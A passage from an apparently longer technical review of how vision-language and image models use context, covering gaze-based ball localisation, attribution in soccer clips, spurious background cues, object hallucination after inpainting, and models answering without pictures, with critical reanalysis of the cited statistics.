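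Volleyball is the exception. Gemini put about 78% of its guesses in the window, which held 46% of the ball's cells. In one of the paper's examples, these guesses cluster at the net in the middle of the picture, where the ball was unlikely to be because hitting the net would probably have ended the play. But people put 74% of their guesses in the window too and still did well at volleyball, so this habit can't explain much of why they were more accurate than Gemini.

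The paper notes that people favour the centre, but that their guesses are more varied than the models'. It measures variety by normalised entropy, which is 0 if every guess falls in the same cell and 1 if the guesses are spread evenly over the grid. People scored 0.855 overall, and the models scored 0.698 to 0.808. However, the human figure pools three clicks from each of 50 people, while each model's figure pools its repeated answers at a temperature that favours the most likely ones. Some difference would therefore appear even if each person followed a rule as simple as a model's.

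### Does it help to mention gaze?

If the models could read gaze but did not use it unprompted, a hint should help. In basketball, the cue-directed prompt reduced Gemini's average miss from 132 to 119 pixels. In volleyball, it made no difference to Gemini, and GPT's average miss rose from 143 to 149 pixels. The chain-of-thought prompt made GPT's misses larger in all three sports. It gave Gemini its best accuracy in soccer and its worst in basketball. With only 50 pictures per sport, an accuracy of 17% can be uncertain by as much as 5 percentage points either way, so small differences between prompts are weak evidence that one works better than another.

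The prompts had a clearer effect on the models' written explanations. Balamurugan and colleagues used another model to turn each explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then checked whether it was closer to sample explanations about pose or about gaze. People's explanations were fairly evenly divided, while the models' leaned towards pose. With the chain-of-thought prompt, the models wrote about gaze more often, but their guesses did not reliably improve. A prompt that asks where the players are looking will produce more text about looking, and that text may not describe how the model reached its answer.

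An example in the supplement shows how little the extra step can add. When asked where the players in a volleyball picture were looking, Gemini answered that it is hard to be certain without seeing their eyes, and that players about to receive are probably watching the ball or their opponents. This gave the final step no gaze direction to use. GPT's notes contained directions, but they put some of the same players in different cells from one answer to the next. GPT's final explanation placed the ball just above the net, but it chose cell E5, where its own notes had placed a player on the near side of the net.

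Llama and Qwen gave nearly identical results, even though they come from different companies and have different designs. Their average misses are within 2 pixels of each other in all nine combinations of sport and prompt, and their centre ratios and entropies match almost as well. In volleyball with the chain-of-thought prompt, both missed by about 272 pixels, much more than they would have by always pointing to the middle of the image. Two models interpreting the players independently would be unlikely to agree so closely. Both may have kept returning to the same default cells, or the software may have processed their answers incorrectly. Either way, their results provide little evidence about how models use social cues.

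### Reading gaze and using it

To find the ball from gaze, a model has to work out where each player is looking and then combine those directions. One player's gaze gives a line across the picture, and a second player's gaze can show where on the line the ball is. Spot the Ball scores only the final answer, so a wrong answer doesn't show which step failed.

In *Eyes on VLM*, Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues (2026) tested the first step on its own. They marked a person's head in a photograph and asked models to locate the point the person was looking at. One of their measures is the angle in the picture between the predicted and true directions of gaze. The right-hand column below converts the average angle into a sideways miss for a ball three grid cells from the player. For example, an error of 16.4° gives a miss of 3 × tan 16.4° = 0.9 cells.

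| | Average error in direction | Sideways miss at three cells |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 11.0° | 0.6 cells |
| MTGS, a specialist gaze system | 11.0° | 0.6 cells |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.4° | 0.9 cells |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.4° | 1.2 cells |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.3° | 1.4 cells |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29.9° | 1.7 cells |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after gaze training | 14.2° | 0.8 cells |

The untrained models in the table received a detailed prompt with two worked examples. On the full test, Qwen3-VL-8B's error was 48.5° with a plain question, enough to put the guess more than three cells off to the side. Asking for a step-by-step analysis reduced the error to 36.2°, and the detailed prompt reduced it to 30.7°. Step-by-step prompts can therefore improve gaze reading, even though they didn't reliably help in Spot the Ball. The model in that paper, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, is older than Qwen3-VL-8B and about the same size,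 so it probably could not read gaze well enough to benefit from a hint.

Wang and colleagues also found that models did much worse when they had to answer with a grid cell instead of coordinates. Spot the Ball requires models to give a grid label, while people click on the cell. Some of the gap between models and people may come from this difference in answer format, and asking the same models for coordinates would show how much.

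The gaze test is easier than finding a missing ball in one respect. The object the person is looking at is usually still in the photograph, so a model can pick something conspicuous in roughly the right direction, whereas a removed ball leaves no such object to pick. The models in *Eyes on VLM* mostly answered correctly when the target stood out and suited the person's activity, and their answers scattered when it did not.

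Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, made that kind of guessing harder by photographing a person at a table looking at one of two, three or four objects and controlling which way the head was turned. When the person turned naturally, GPT-5.2 chose the right object 64%, 46% and 31% of the time with two, three and four objects, not far above chance (50%, 33% and 25%). In a similar set, people scored 94%, 88% and 76%. When the head faced one object and the eyes another, GPT-5.2 chose the object in front of the head more often than the one the person was looking at. Higher resolution did not help.

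This failure to read eyes probably explains little about sports pictures. A volleyball player who fills 6,600 pixels might be about 115 pixels tall, with a head about 16 pixels high. Nobody can read eyes at that size, so what people call gaze in these pictures must mostly be head direction. Zhang and colleagues also report a more relevant result. The models fell short of people even when head and eyes pointed to the same object, which means they were poor at using head direction, the cue they favoured.

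Training can largely fix the reading step. *OmniGF* (Miao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started with Qwen3-VL-4B, whose average miss was 0.340 on a scale where each side of the picture has length 1. Training the model to write gaze coordinates reduced the miss to 0.114. Adding a component that produces a map of likely gaze points reduced it to 0.104, and adding a separate close-up of each head reduced it to 0.091, compared with one person's average of 0.096 on the same test. The gain from the close-ups suggests that small heads lose useful detail when the model receives only the whole picture, which would be a particular problem in volleyball.

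There is less evidence about the second step. In an earlier study of only soccer pictures, Balamurugan and colleagues found that providing pose and gaze information improved GPT-4o's guesses but left them well below human accuracy. If that information was accurate, the remaining gap comes from how the model used it, but if the model inferred the pose and gaze from the picture itself, the errors could have come from that inference.

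A cleaner test would be to draw each player's correct line of gaze and ask the model where the ball was. It would also need current models, because there appear to be no published Spot the Ball results for models newer than the original four. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error of 16.4° is small enough that combining several players' gazes might locate a ball to within about a cell, provided the errors are not all in the same direction.

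## When the play is in full view, do models use the evidence that decides the answer?

When the ball is not visible, a model can only use context. When the whole play is visible, the ball, the shot or the referee's card can determine the correct answer, and researchers can check whether the model's answer depends on that evidence.

*SoccerLens* (Elsharkawi, Sait and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use the relevant evidence to name soccer events in 200 broadcast clips. The most accurate model named 66% of the events correctly, but the point that an attribution map showed contributing most to its answer lay on relevant evidence in just under half of the frames. The paper concludes that soccer models take shortcuts, which may well be true, but its measurements are weak support for that. Experiments that cover up or swap parts of a picture give better evidence, though most of them involve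 objects other than balls.

### What counts as evidence of a goal

The clips cover 13 kinds of event, such as goals, corners and red cards. Each lasts 30 seconds, and the models receive one frame per second. Professional annotators drew boxes around three kinds of cue. For a goal, these were:

- primary cues, which are the shot, the ball and the assist
- secondary cues, which take in more of the scene, such as the goalmouth, the goalkeeper and the net
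- common cues, which accompany a goal without being part of it, such as celebrating players, cheering fans and the updated scoreboard.

A model that recognises goals from celebrations would usually be right, but it would also report a goal when players celebrate and the referee then rules offside.

Elsharkawi and colleagues tested two soccer models, MatchVision and SoccerMaster, and SigLIP, a general model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. All three choose from the 13 labels instead of writing an answer. The researchers made the attribution maps from the models' attention weights, which control how much one image patch draws on another. They multiplied each weight by how strongly a small change in it would affect the chosen label's score, kept the positive products, and accumulated them from layer to layer. For the two soccer models, which also pass information between frames,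 they dimmed the maps of frames that contributed less.

Three of their measures compare the maps with the boxes:

energy = attribution inside the boxes / attribution in the whole frame

pointing = share of frames in which the pixel with the highest attribution is inside a box

temporal IoU = frames in both sets / frames in either set

The two sets in the last formula are the frames that contain a cue and the frames whose average attribution is more than half that of the clip's highest-scoring frame.

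| | SigLIP | MatchVision | SoccerMaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events named correctly | 7.5% | 62.5% | 66.0% |
| Energy, primary cues | 16.5% | 26.3% | 24.4% |
| Energy, all cues | 22.7% | 39.2% | 37.0% |
| Pointing, primary cues | 24.7% | 30.3% | 35.6% |
| Pointing, all cues | 28.0% | 44.3% | 49.8% |
| Temporal IoU, primary cues | 19.3% | 11.9% | 8.1% |
| Temporal IoU, all cues | 28.7% | 15.3% | 15.4% |

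### Is 49.8% a low score?

A score of 50% has no special meaning on these measures, though Elsharkawi and colleagues stress that no model exceeds it on any of them. If a map spread its attribution evenly over the frame, its energy would equal the share of the frame that the boxes cover. That share could be 5% or 40%, and the paper doesn't report it. Adding boxes to a frame can only raise its energy and pointing scores, so part of the rise from primary cues to all cues is automatic.

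SigLIP is a rough baseline. Its accuracy was 7.5%, no better than picking one of the 13 labels at random (7.7%) and below the 12% from always answering "goal". Its highest-attribution pixel was still inside a box in 25% to 31% of frames, perhaps because the boxes often contain players, who stand out against grass. On this attribution measure, SoccerMaster's 49.8% is about 22 points above SigLIP's score for the same cues. Soccer training seems to have moved attribution towards the relevant regions, though we can't say how far it should have moved.

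Scores for the different sets of cues are also hard to compare. SigLIP's pointing score falls from 30.6% with primary and secondary cues to 28.0% when the common cues are added, which could not happen if both figures covered the same frames. The second figure probably includes extra frames that contain only common cues.

The score for all cues also counts attribution on the scoreboard as a success, although reading the scoreboard is one of the shortcuts that worried the researchers. The score for primary cues avoids this, but it counts attribution on the goalkeeper as a failure.

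The temporal results are even harder to interpret, because a map that marked every frame as important would beat all three models. It would score 36.8%, since 2,209 of the 6,000 frames contain a cue. SigLIP scored highest of the three even though it passes no information between frames. Elsharkawi and colleagues infer that soccer training made the specialists favour frames with broadcast shortcuts, but SigLIP may simply have spread its attribution more evenly over time. A model that relied only on the frame with the shot would score about 9%, because the average clip has 11 frames with cues.

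The researchers also argue that a more accurate model isn't necessarily better grounded, since SoccerMaster names more events correctly than MatchVision but has lower energy. However, the difference in accuracy is only seven clips out of 200, which could easily be chance, and SoccerMaster does better on pointing. Results for individual events are even less reliable, because there are only seven throw-ins, seven second yellow cards and three red cards. Throw-ins are still one of the paper's main examples of failure.

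In some clips, the decisive evidence may never have reached the model. A shot at 20 metres per second travels 20 metres between sampled frames, so the frames may not show the ball crossing the line. MatchVision also shrinks each frame to 224 pixels across, so a ball 40 pixels wide in the broadcast would be fewer than 5 pixels wide in the model's input. If the decisive evidence is missing, the celebration may be the best evidence left, and using it would be good inference.

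Even with a perfect set of boxes, an attribution map does not show whether the answer would change without the highlighted region. To find out, someone would have to cover the celebration and the scoreboard and check whether the model still answers "goal". The SoccerLens boxes would make that fairly easy.

### Covering the player or the ball

Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar ran this kind of test with tennis rackets in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021). They trained a small image classifier on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs in which 99% of the pictures with a tennis racket also contain a person. The classifier recognised 86.6% of rackets in photographs with people and 41.2% in photographs without.

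That gap alone doesn't prove that the people mattered, since a racket without a player might be harder to see, for example if it is half-hidden in a bag. So the researchers took photographs with both and covered the people with grey boxes, without removing the racket. The classifier's answer about the racket changed 63% of the time. Some of these changes may be due to the grey boxes themselves or to the loss of the hand around the handle, but together the two results are good evidence that the classifier relied on the player.

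The classifier seems to have used the player mainly to confirm what might be a racket. It did not report a racket every time it detected a person, since false reports were only 0.5 percentage points more common in photographs with people than in those without. More than half of COCO's photographs contain a person and only 3% contain a racket, so reporting a racket for every person would usually have been wrong.

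Plumb and colleagues used their method, SPIRE, to test about 2,700 pairs of objects. For 29 pairs, removing one object from the image changed the model's answer about the other at least 40% of the time. Its answers about frisbees depended on both people and dogs. Retraining on edited photographs, in which the paired objects no longer tended to appear together, reduced the difference in recognition with and without the paired object by about 14% on average, so most of the reliance remained.

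In one of their examples, an attribution map suggested that the classifier was not using the person in a photograph. But when they covered the person, the classifier missed the racket, and when they covered the racket instead, it still reported one. This matters for SoccerLens because attribution in the right place does not guarantee that the model's answer is grounded in the right evidence.

The classifier was small and old, but newer models show similar gaps. *SpurLens* (2025) compared photographs with and without a suspected cue and found that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini did 17 percentage points better on alligators when the picture included water.

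*Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022) tested whether classifiers still give an object's label when the object is hidden. It used 15 ImageNet classes, including volleyballs, hockey pucks, skis and baseball players, chosen because in an earlier analysis of one network the five features that contributed most to each class were all spurious. The researchers covered the object in grey, covered its whole bounding box, or replaced the box with a neighbouring piece of the picture. DeiT, a general image classifier with 1,000 labels, still gave the missing object's label more than half the time. After the researchers retrained its last layer to choose among only the 15 classes, it scored 96.8% on intact photographs and 80% to 84% with the object gone.

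These figures pool all 15 classes, so they don't give separate scores for volleyballs or pucks. They show that the background was usually enough to choose the label, but not that the classifier ignores a volleyball when there is one. When a classifier must choose one of 15 labels for a volleyball match without a ball, "volleyball" is still the best answer.

Moayeri and colleagues tested classifiers on photographs with the object still in view, adding equal amounts of visual noise to either the object or the background. In many of these tests, background noise reduced accuracy more, which suggests that the classifiers relied more on the surroundings. However, a puck is much smaller than a rink, so the result depends on how "equal" is defined. Under one definition, and with only a little noise, the retrained classifiers were about as sensitive to these objects as to ordinary ones.

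The objects in these 15 classes were smaller and further from the centre than those in a set of ordinary classes, and Moayeri and colleagues suspected that this encouraged reliance on the background. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) tested this in *Corner Cases* by cutting out objects and pasting them at different sizes and positions onto backgrounds with the original object removed. When objects filled a quarter of the picture, ResNet-50, a standard classifier, recognised 65.9% of them on their own backgrounds and 46.6% on random ones. When they filled a sixteenth, the figures were 38.6% and 8.7%. Swapping the background therefore reduced correct answers by 29% for large objects and 77% for small ones. Moving the object to a corner made much less difference.

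A classifier that gives more weight to context as the object shrinks is roughly following Bayes' rule, although these figures don't show whether it gives the right amount. This matters for sports mainly because the ball is so small. A ball 40 pixels across in a full broadcast frame fills about one 1,300th of the picture, far less than the smallest objects in this test. Volleyball and basketball were also among the classes that another classifier recognised best with the object removed.

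### Putting the action in the wrong place

Video researchers found the same problem in action recognition, where a model identifies what someone is doing. In *UCF101*, a set of short clips that includes many sports, people play basketball on basketball courts and swim in pools, so the background can reveal the action. *Human Action Recognition without Human* (He, Shirakabe and colleagues, 2016) blacked out the middle of each frame, where the person usually is. The model still identified 47.4% of the actions, compared with 56.9% when it received only the middle and 84.3% with the whole frame. Parts of people could still be in view, however, because the black patch covered a fixed area.

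Choi, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*, measured how much the location alone reveals about the action. They fitted a simple classifier to the output of a network trained to recognise places, and it correctly named 59.7% of the actions in *UCF101*, where chance is 1%. This shows a correlation in the data, but a model trained on these clips need not rely on it. They found better evidence of reliance by training a video model in a way that discouraged it from using the scene, then retraining it on other collections. This raised accuracy most where the scene revealed little about the action. Accuracy rose from 18.0% to 20.5% on a set of diving videos, which all have similar settings, and from 83.5% to 84.5% on *UCF101*.

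Newer experiments place a person from one video into the setting of another, for example someone eating ice cream on a basketball court. In *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025) gave models five possible answers for each video: the person's action, the action that suits the background and three random actions.

| | Chose the person's action | Chose the background's action |
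|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2 | 25.5% | 58.9% |
| CLIP | 29.3% | 53.7% |
| Slow-Only, a video classifier | 35.8% | 55.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 40.3% | 48.8% |
| InternVL3-78B | 45.7% | 48.4% |

The two InternVL3 vision-language models did best, but they still chose the background's action more often than the person's. The larger one made almost as many background errors as the smaller, despite being about ten times its size. Giving the model more frames made it choose the person's action more often and the background's less often, presumably because movement is part of what defines an action. SigLIP2 and CLIP received only one frame, which put them at a slight disadvantage.

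The effect also depends heavily on the background. CLIP labelled 89% of the videos set in a weather studio as "presenting weather forecast", and 69% of those on an ice rink as "ice skating". A background from a ballet clip never led it to choose "dancing ballet". Zhou and colleagues explain that backgrounds mislead most when they are distinctive and nearly always go with one action. Basketball courts and soccer pitches fit that description well.

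Cutting people out of videos can remove evidence of the action, such as an ice cream, and a model would then be right to rely more on the background. Two other projects avoid this problem. *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (2026) describes computer-generated people performing actions in three outdoor settings. Accuracy hardly changed between settings for jogging and cartwheels but changed a lot for golf, and an autumn park pushed models towards answers such as "golf" whatever the person was doing. For *MASH-VLM* (2025), Bae, Kim and colleagues collected 719 real videos of actions in unusual places, such as kicking a ball on a basketball court. They found that the action can also mislead models about the setting. Given a video of people boxing in a library, existing models said the setting was a boxing ring.

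### Objects that do not belong

The COOCo experiments described earlier apply the same idea to still pictures outside sport. Six models named objects that did or did not suit the scene, and they did much worse on replacements unrelated to the scene than on the original objects. The details of the experiment help show how much of that gap comes from the scene.

Merlo and colleagues started with 2,241 photographs without people or animals. They erased one object from each and used an image generator to paint in others of similar real-world size. A large piece of ham might replace an office laptop, for example. They measured how well each object suited its scene by comparing lists of numbers that represent the meanings of the object's name and the scene's name. Another model then checked that the new object was recognisable, which left 18,395 pictures, including 1,862 of the original photographs.

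The models did slightly better on pictures in which the generator had replaced a laptop with another laptop than on the originals, which suggests that poor editing didn't cause the gap. This control isn't perfect, because an image generator may draw a laptop on a desk better than a ham on a desk. But the researchers also used real photographs in which someone had placed a fitting or unfitting object in the room. LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, a very small model that they studied in detail, named 37.9% of the fitting objects and 22.7% of the unfitting ones.

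Merlo and colleagues then covered the object, its surroundings or the whole picture with visual noise, to see whether models rely more on the scene as the object becomes harder to make out. For the small model, the results were:

| Where the noise was | Original objects named | Unrelated replacements named |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 83.7% | 37.6% |
| Surroundings only, heavy | 84.7% | 37.7% |
| Object only, moderate | 44.3% | 4.3% |
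| Whole picture, moderate | 47.4% | 9.7% |
| Object only, heavy | 22.8% | 0.7% |
| Whole picture, heavy | 20.0% | 3.0% |

With heavy noise on the object alone, the model named 22.8% of the original objects but almost none of the replacements. A clear view of the surroundings seems to have helped only a little with the originals. The model named 20.0% of them when heavy noise covered the scene too, and with moderate noise it did slightly better without the clear scene. The original objects may be easier to recognise through noise, or enough of the noisy scene may have remained visible to help.

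Clear surroundings did make the model worse at naming objects unrelated to the scene. With moderate noise on the object, it named 4.3% of them in a clear scene and 9.7% in a noisy one. When the object was clear, noise in the surroundings made no real difference to this model, although it improved naming of these objects on average across the six models. Reliance on context therefore depends on the model and on how clear the object is, even within the same experiment. All six models had at most about 7 billion parameters, so larger current models may behave differently.

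The researchers also measured how much of the small model's attention went to the object. The model gave more attention to objects that did not suit the scene, even when it named them wrongly. It also generally gave more attention to objects it named correctly than to those it got wrong. But on a measure like SoccerLens's energy, the model could still score as better grounded on the unrelated objects than on the originals, even though it named the unrelated ones correctly less than half as often.

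## What do models say when the object, or the whole picture, is missing?

When a ham replaces a laptop in an image, the model still has an object to name. Other researchers have removed the object by inpainting, so the model is wrong if it reports seeing it. Some have erased one essential part of an object, or asked about a picture without providing it.

### Tennis without the ball

Researchers often test for hallucinated objects by asking models yes-or-no questions about things that a photograph does not contain. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE, a widely used test of this kind, and found that models were especially prone to report absent objects that often appear alongside the ones in the picture. Such a test can be too easy if it asks about an unlikely object, such as a horse on a tennis court. If the object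 is present, a model that tends to answer "yes" will be right without using the picture.

He, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, dealt with both problems by asking the same question about two versions of a photograph. They took pictures from COCO, picked objects that appeared only once, and removed them with LaMa, an inpainting program. In one example, a tennis scene lost its ball. They discarded edits that left traces of the object, which left 5,504 pairs. For each pair they asked "Is there a sports ball in the image?", or the equivalent for another object, and calculated two scores:

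acc = originals answered "yes" / all pairs

acc+ = pairs answered "yes" for the original and "no" for the edited picture / all pairs

A model that always answers "yes" gets 100% on the first score and 0% on the second. These are the results for eight of the 15 models:

| | Sports equipment, acc | Sports equipment, acc+ | All objects, acc+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 99.9% | 25.5% | 39.2% |
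| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 99.9% | 8.7% | 27.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 98.2% | 47.8% | 67.1% |
| SPHINX | 99.6% | 11.1% | 37.6% |
| SPHINX-1k | 99.2% | 36.6% | 53.7% |
| Monkey-Chat | 93.5% | 56.3% | 68.2% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 92.8% | 55.4% | 67.2% |
| GLaMM | 100% | 0% | 6.0% |

LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" for nearly every original sports picture but got only a quarter of the pairs of original and edited pictures right, so it must have said the missing object was present in about three quarters of the edited pictures. All 15 models did worse on sports equipment than on objects overall. COCO's sports category includes rackets, skis and surfboards, so these figures do not give a separate rate for balls.

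Some of these errors probably come from low-resolution input. SPHINX receives a picture 224 pixels across. SPHINX-1k receives one 448 pixels across, and its acc+ for sports equipment is more than three times as high as that of SPHINX. Bayes' rule explains why more detail helps a model tell that an object is absent. The model in the earlier example seldom missed a visible ball, so finding none reduced the probability of one to 28%. If it missed half of all balls, finding none would reduce the probability only to 90%, and "yes" would be the best answer when asked whether there was a ball.

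This excuse doesn't work for someone who wants to know what the model found, and it is less plausible for large objects. The models are old and most are small, but the experiment shows that a score of 99.9% on ordinary pictures can be almost no guide to whether a model would detect that the ball was missing.

### Counting the changes

An earlier benchmark, *BEAF* (Moon, Nam and colleagues, 2024), separates the ways in which a model can fail such a test. It has 500 COCO photographs and 1,727 edited copies, each with one kind of object removed. People retouched the copies that still had shadows or fragments, since a leftover tail would reveal that there had been a cat. The benchmark sorts each pair of answers about a removed object into four outcomes, which add up to 100% apart from rounding:

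| Answer before and after removal | Name in BEAF | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InstructBLIP-13B | Shikra-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, then no | True understanding | 24.3% | 11.1% | 52.7% |
| Yes, then yes | Stubbornness (positive) | 72.0% | 84.4% | 31.2% |
| No, then no | Stubbornness (negative) | 3.5% | 4.2% | 15.7% |
| No, then yes | Ignorance | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

The first outcome, "true understanding", is the same measure as acc+. The name overstates the result, because a model could notice the change from a smudge in the background. In the other rows, the models mostly failed by repeating "yes", and Shikra also missed more of the objects that were there.

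A fifth measure, indecision, covers the objects that the editors left alone:

indecision = (answers that go from right to wrong or from wrong to right) / all questions about untouched objects

The figure was between 5% and 7% for all six models. Some of this may be because the models respond unstably to any change in the picture, but it could also be an effect of context. In one photograph, removing a couch led Shikra to give a wrong answer about a book.

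Ordinary accuracy hides most of the failure. LLaVA-1.5-13B answered 74.9% of all BEAF questions correctly, three times its score for true understanding, because most of the questions were about other objects. Moon and colleagues also suggest that models that score higher on standard tests hallucinate more. But their comparison with one such test, VQA v2, can't establish a trend because it covers only three models, which all scored between 77.4% and 79.4%.

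### Replacing the skier with a bear

Erasing an object shows whether a model detects its absence, but not how much the object had helped the model recognise its neighbours. To measure this, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-HalBench*, replaced objects with unlikely ones, such as a bear in place of a person on skis. For each object, they listed replacements that seldom appear with something else in the photograph. Google's Gemini picked one that would look plausible and described the new scene, and an image generator painted in the replacement. After checking by hand, the researchers had 1,387 edited pictures from 757 originals.

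They asked about three kinds of object and calculated a measure for each:

- For an object that stays in the picture, such as the skis, the measure is the fall in accuracy after the replacement.
- For an object that is absent from both pictures but usually accompanies the one that was replaced, it is the rise in accuracy. A rise means that the original object had been causing false reports.
- For the new object, such as the bear, it is the share of pictures in which the model says it isn't there.

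Across nine models, accuracy on the objects that were not replaced fell by 1.8 to 8.1 percentage points. These drops are modest, and the editing may account for part of them, though Xu and colleagues take them as proof of general vulnerability. The image generator edited an area slightly larger than the original object, so it could have damaged the skis when it replaced the skier with a bear. Replacing the skier with another skier, as the COOCo researchers did with laptops, would have shown how much of the drop came from the editing.

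The effect was clearest in the second measure, but only for some models. Kimi-VL-A3B wrongly reported 24.8% of the absent companions as present in the originals and 14.6% after the replacement. For seven of the nine models, the change was less than 3 percentage points.

The third measure is harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed 27.3% of the new objects, but this may reflect a tendency to answer "no" rather than heavy reliance on the scene, since the model also missed 30% of the ordinary objects in the unedited photographs and made very few false reports.

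These results are compatible with the tennis experiment, although the effects are much smaller than the failures there. Replacing one person leaves the snow, the slope and the other skiers in place, so it measures the influence of one cue among many. In the tennis experiment, He and colleagues left the rest of the scene intact and asked about the one thing that was missing.

### An aeroplane without engines

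A tennis photograph without a ball is plausible, since the ball is often out of frame, but an aeroplane without engines is much less likely. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) removed essential parts such as engines from 118 photographs, mostly with Google's image editor Nano Banana 2, and checked every edit by eye. They asked ten models whether the removed part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible.

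The models reported the part 93% to 98% of the time on the original photographs, but correctly answered "not visible" only 44% to 75% of the time on the edited ones.

| | Not visible (right) | Hard to see (wrong) | Clearly visible (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 75.4% | 1.7% | 22.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.3% | 2.5% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.6% | 16.9% | 25.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 47.5% | 0.8% | 51.7% |
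| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.1% | 39.8% | 16.1% |

The ranking of the models depends on which errors are counted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest accuracy of the ten models, but it was the least likely to call a missing part clearly visible. Most of its wrong answers were "hard to see", which might prompt a user to check.

The researchers picked the pictures by hand and describe the set as a stress test, so its error rates do not estimate how often models make this mistake in ordinary use. With 118 pictures, a score near 58% could be off by about 9 points in either direction, so the models in the middle of the ranking are hard to tell apart. The gap between scores on the original and edited pictures is far too large to be due to chance.

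Guo and colleagues then tried several ways of helping the models. In one, they added a message from a simulated object detector reporting that it had not detected the part and had low confidence. When the models received the message before answering, the average score of the ten models rose from about 56% to 66%. When they received it after a first answer and had to answer again, the average was about 64%. Qwen 3.5 Plus gained the most, rising from 48.3% to 73.7% with the later message. Gemini 3 Flash's score fell slightly.

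The paper concludes that the models resist correction even from a perfect detector. But the models had no information showing that the detector was perfect, and "low confidence" could mean that it was unsure. Real detectors also miss many parts. At its default setting, OWLv2, which was tested on the same pictures, found 47.4% of the parts in the originals, so it missed 52.6%. It reported nothing in 83.8% of the edited pictures. A report of nothing from OWLv2 is therefore 83.8 / 52.6 = 1.6 times as likely when the part is missing as when it is there, which is weak evidence that should not change many answers.

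Two other remedies had little effect. When three models could crop the picture and adjust its contrast, one improved by about 5 points, another by about 4 and the third not at all. One model cropped a picture to an aeroplane's tail, which clearly showed that the horizontal stabiliser was missing, but it attributed the gap to its own cropping. More reasoning didn't help GPT-5.2, which scored 65.3% at the lowest reasoning setting and 57.6% at the highest, though the drop could be due to chance.

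These results could mean that expectations outweigh clear evidence, or that the models never detect that something is missing. A model asked to find an engine has learned what engines look like, but it may have had little practice recognising a wing without one. The rarity of such aeroplanes does not justify the answer, because the question was about what is visible, and an engine that is hidden or outside the frame is not visible either.

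Models can do better when the question presents a missing object as a normal possibility. In *FORGE* (2026), a test that uses factory images, models receive a structured description of an assembly and name the missing part. The four best models were right 75% to 91% of the time, compared with 23% for random answers, although all the models had some trouble with flat washers. The pictures are too different from those in MissingBench-Verified to compare the scores directly, but the results show that models can sometimes identify a missing part when they are told what to check for.

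### Answering without a picture

The oldest work on this problem removed the whole picture. In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers questions about photographs, and early datasets had very predictable answers. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal et al., 2017) reported that "tennis" was correct for 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", so a model could get many of them right from the language prior alone.

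VQA v2, the second version of the collection, made it harder to answer without looking by pairing most questions with two similar pictures that had different answers. A model that always says "tennis" can be right about only one picture in such a pair. Even so, a model that received only the questions answered 67% of the yes-or-no questions and 27% of the open-ended ones correctly. In 2018, Agrawal and colleagues rearranged the collection into VQA-CP, in which the common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test sets, so relying on a default answer learned in training hurts a model's test score.

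Neither change removes shortcuts that combine the question with something in the picture. For example, a model might answer "tennis" whenever the question mentions a sport and the picture contains a racket, even if the racket is hanging on a shop wall. In *Beyond Question-Based Biases* (2021), Dancette and colleagues searched VQA training data for simple rules like this and collected the test questions that the rules answered wrongly. Models did much worse on these questions, and methods designed to reduce language bias helped little. A blind test, which gives the model no picture, cannot detect such a rule because the rule depends partly on what the picture shows.

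Results from blind tests have become more striking as models have improved. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures, in 20 categories from chest X-rays to street scenes, and gave them to models without the pictures. They call an answer a mirage if it describes the missing picture without any sign of doubt. GPT-5 judged the answers, counting each as a mirage unless it said the picture was missing or expressed uncertainty.

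Every model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro reported exactly 98 people in a nonexistent crowd. When asked which celestial object the image showed, three models answered Saturn, Mars and the Moon. Because they disagreed, each with convincing visual details, they were probably not recalling a particular photograph.

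The rate depended on the prompt's wording. Telling models to base their statements on the visual evidence raised it to 90–100% for most of them. In ordinary chat applications, models reported the missing picture more often, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the message brought the mirages back. That line falsely indicates that a picture exists, so a model that relies on it has been misled about the input, but it should still report that it can't find the picture.

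Models also answer questions about pictures that do not match them. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) paired questions with a blank image, another image of the same kind, or an unrelated one. The models answered as though they had valid evidence in 45% to 88% of these cases before they were trained to decline, and less often afterwards. A user who uploads the wrong photograph of a match could therefore get a confident answer about a ball that the photograph does not show.

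### How much of a test score survives?

Asadi and colleagues also ran four leading models on six standard tests with and without the pictures. Their main measure is

mirage score = accuracy without pictures / accuracy with pictures × 100%

Each model's average was between 70% and 80%, and the averages for individual tests ran from 60% to 99%.

This ratio gives credit for lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no test, a coin flip is right half the time, so a model that scores 75% with the pictures would have a mirage score of 67% if it flipped coins without them. The instructions for the multiple-choice tests also said that the model must select exactly one answer, which left no room to decline. We can correct for guessing by subtracting the chance score from both accuracies:

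share kept above chance = (accuracy without pictures − chance) / (accuracy with pictures − chance)

The paper gives enough detail to do this for three of the tests. MMMU-Pro covers academic subjects and has four options per question. MedXpertQA-MM covers medicine and MicroVQA covers microscopy, and both have five options per question.

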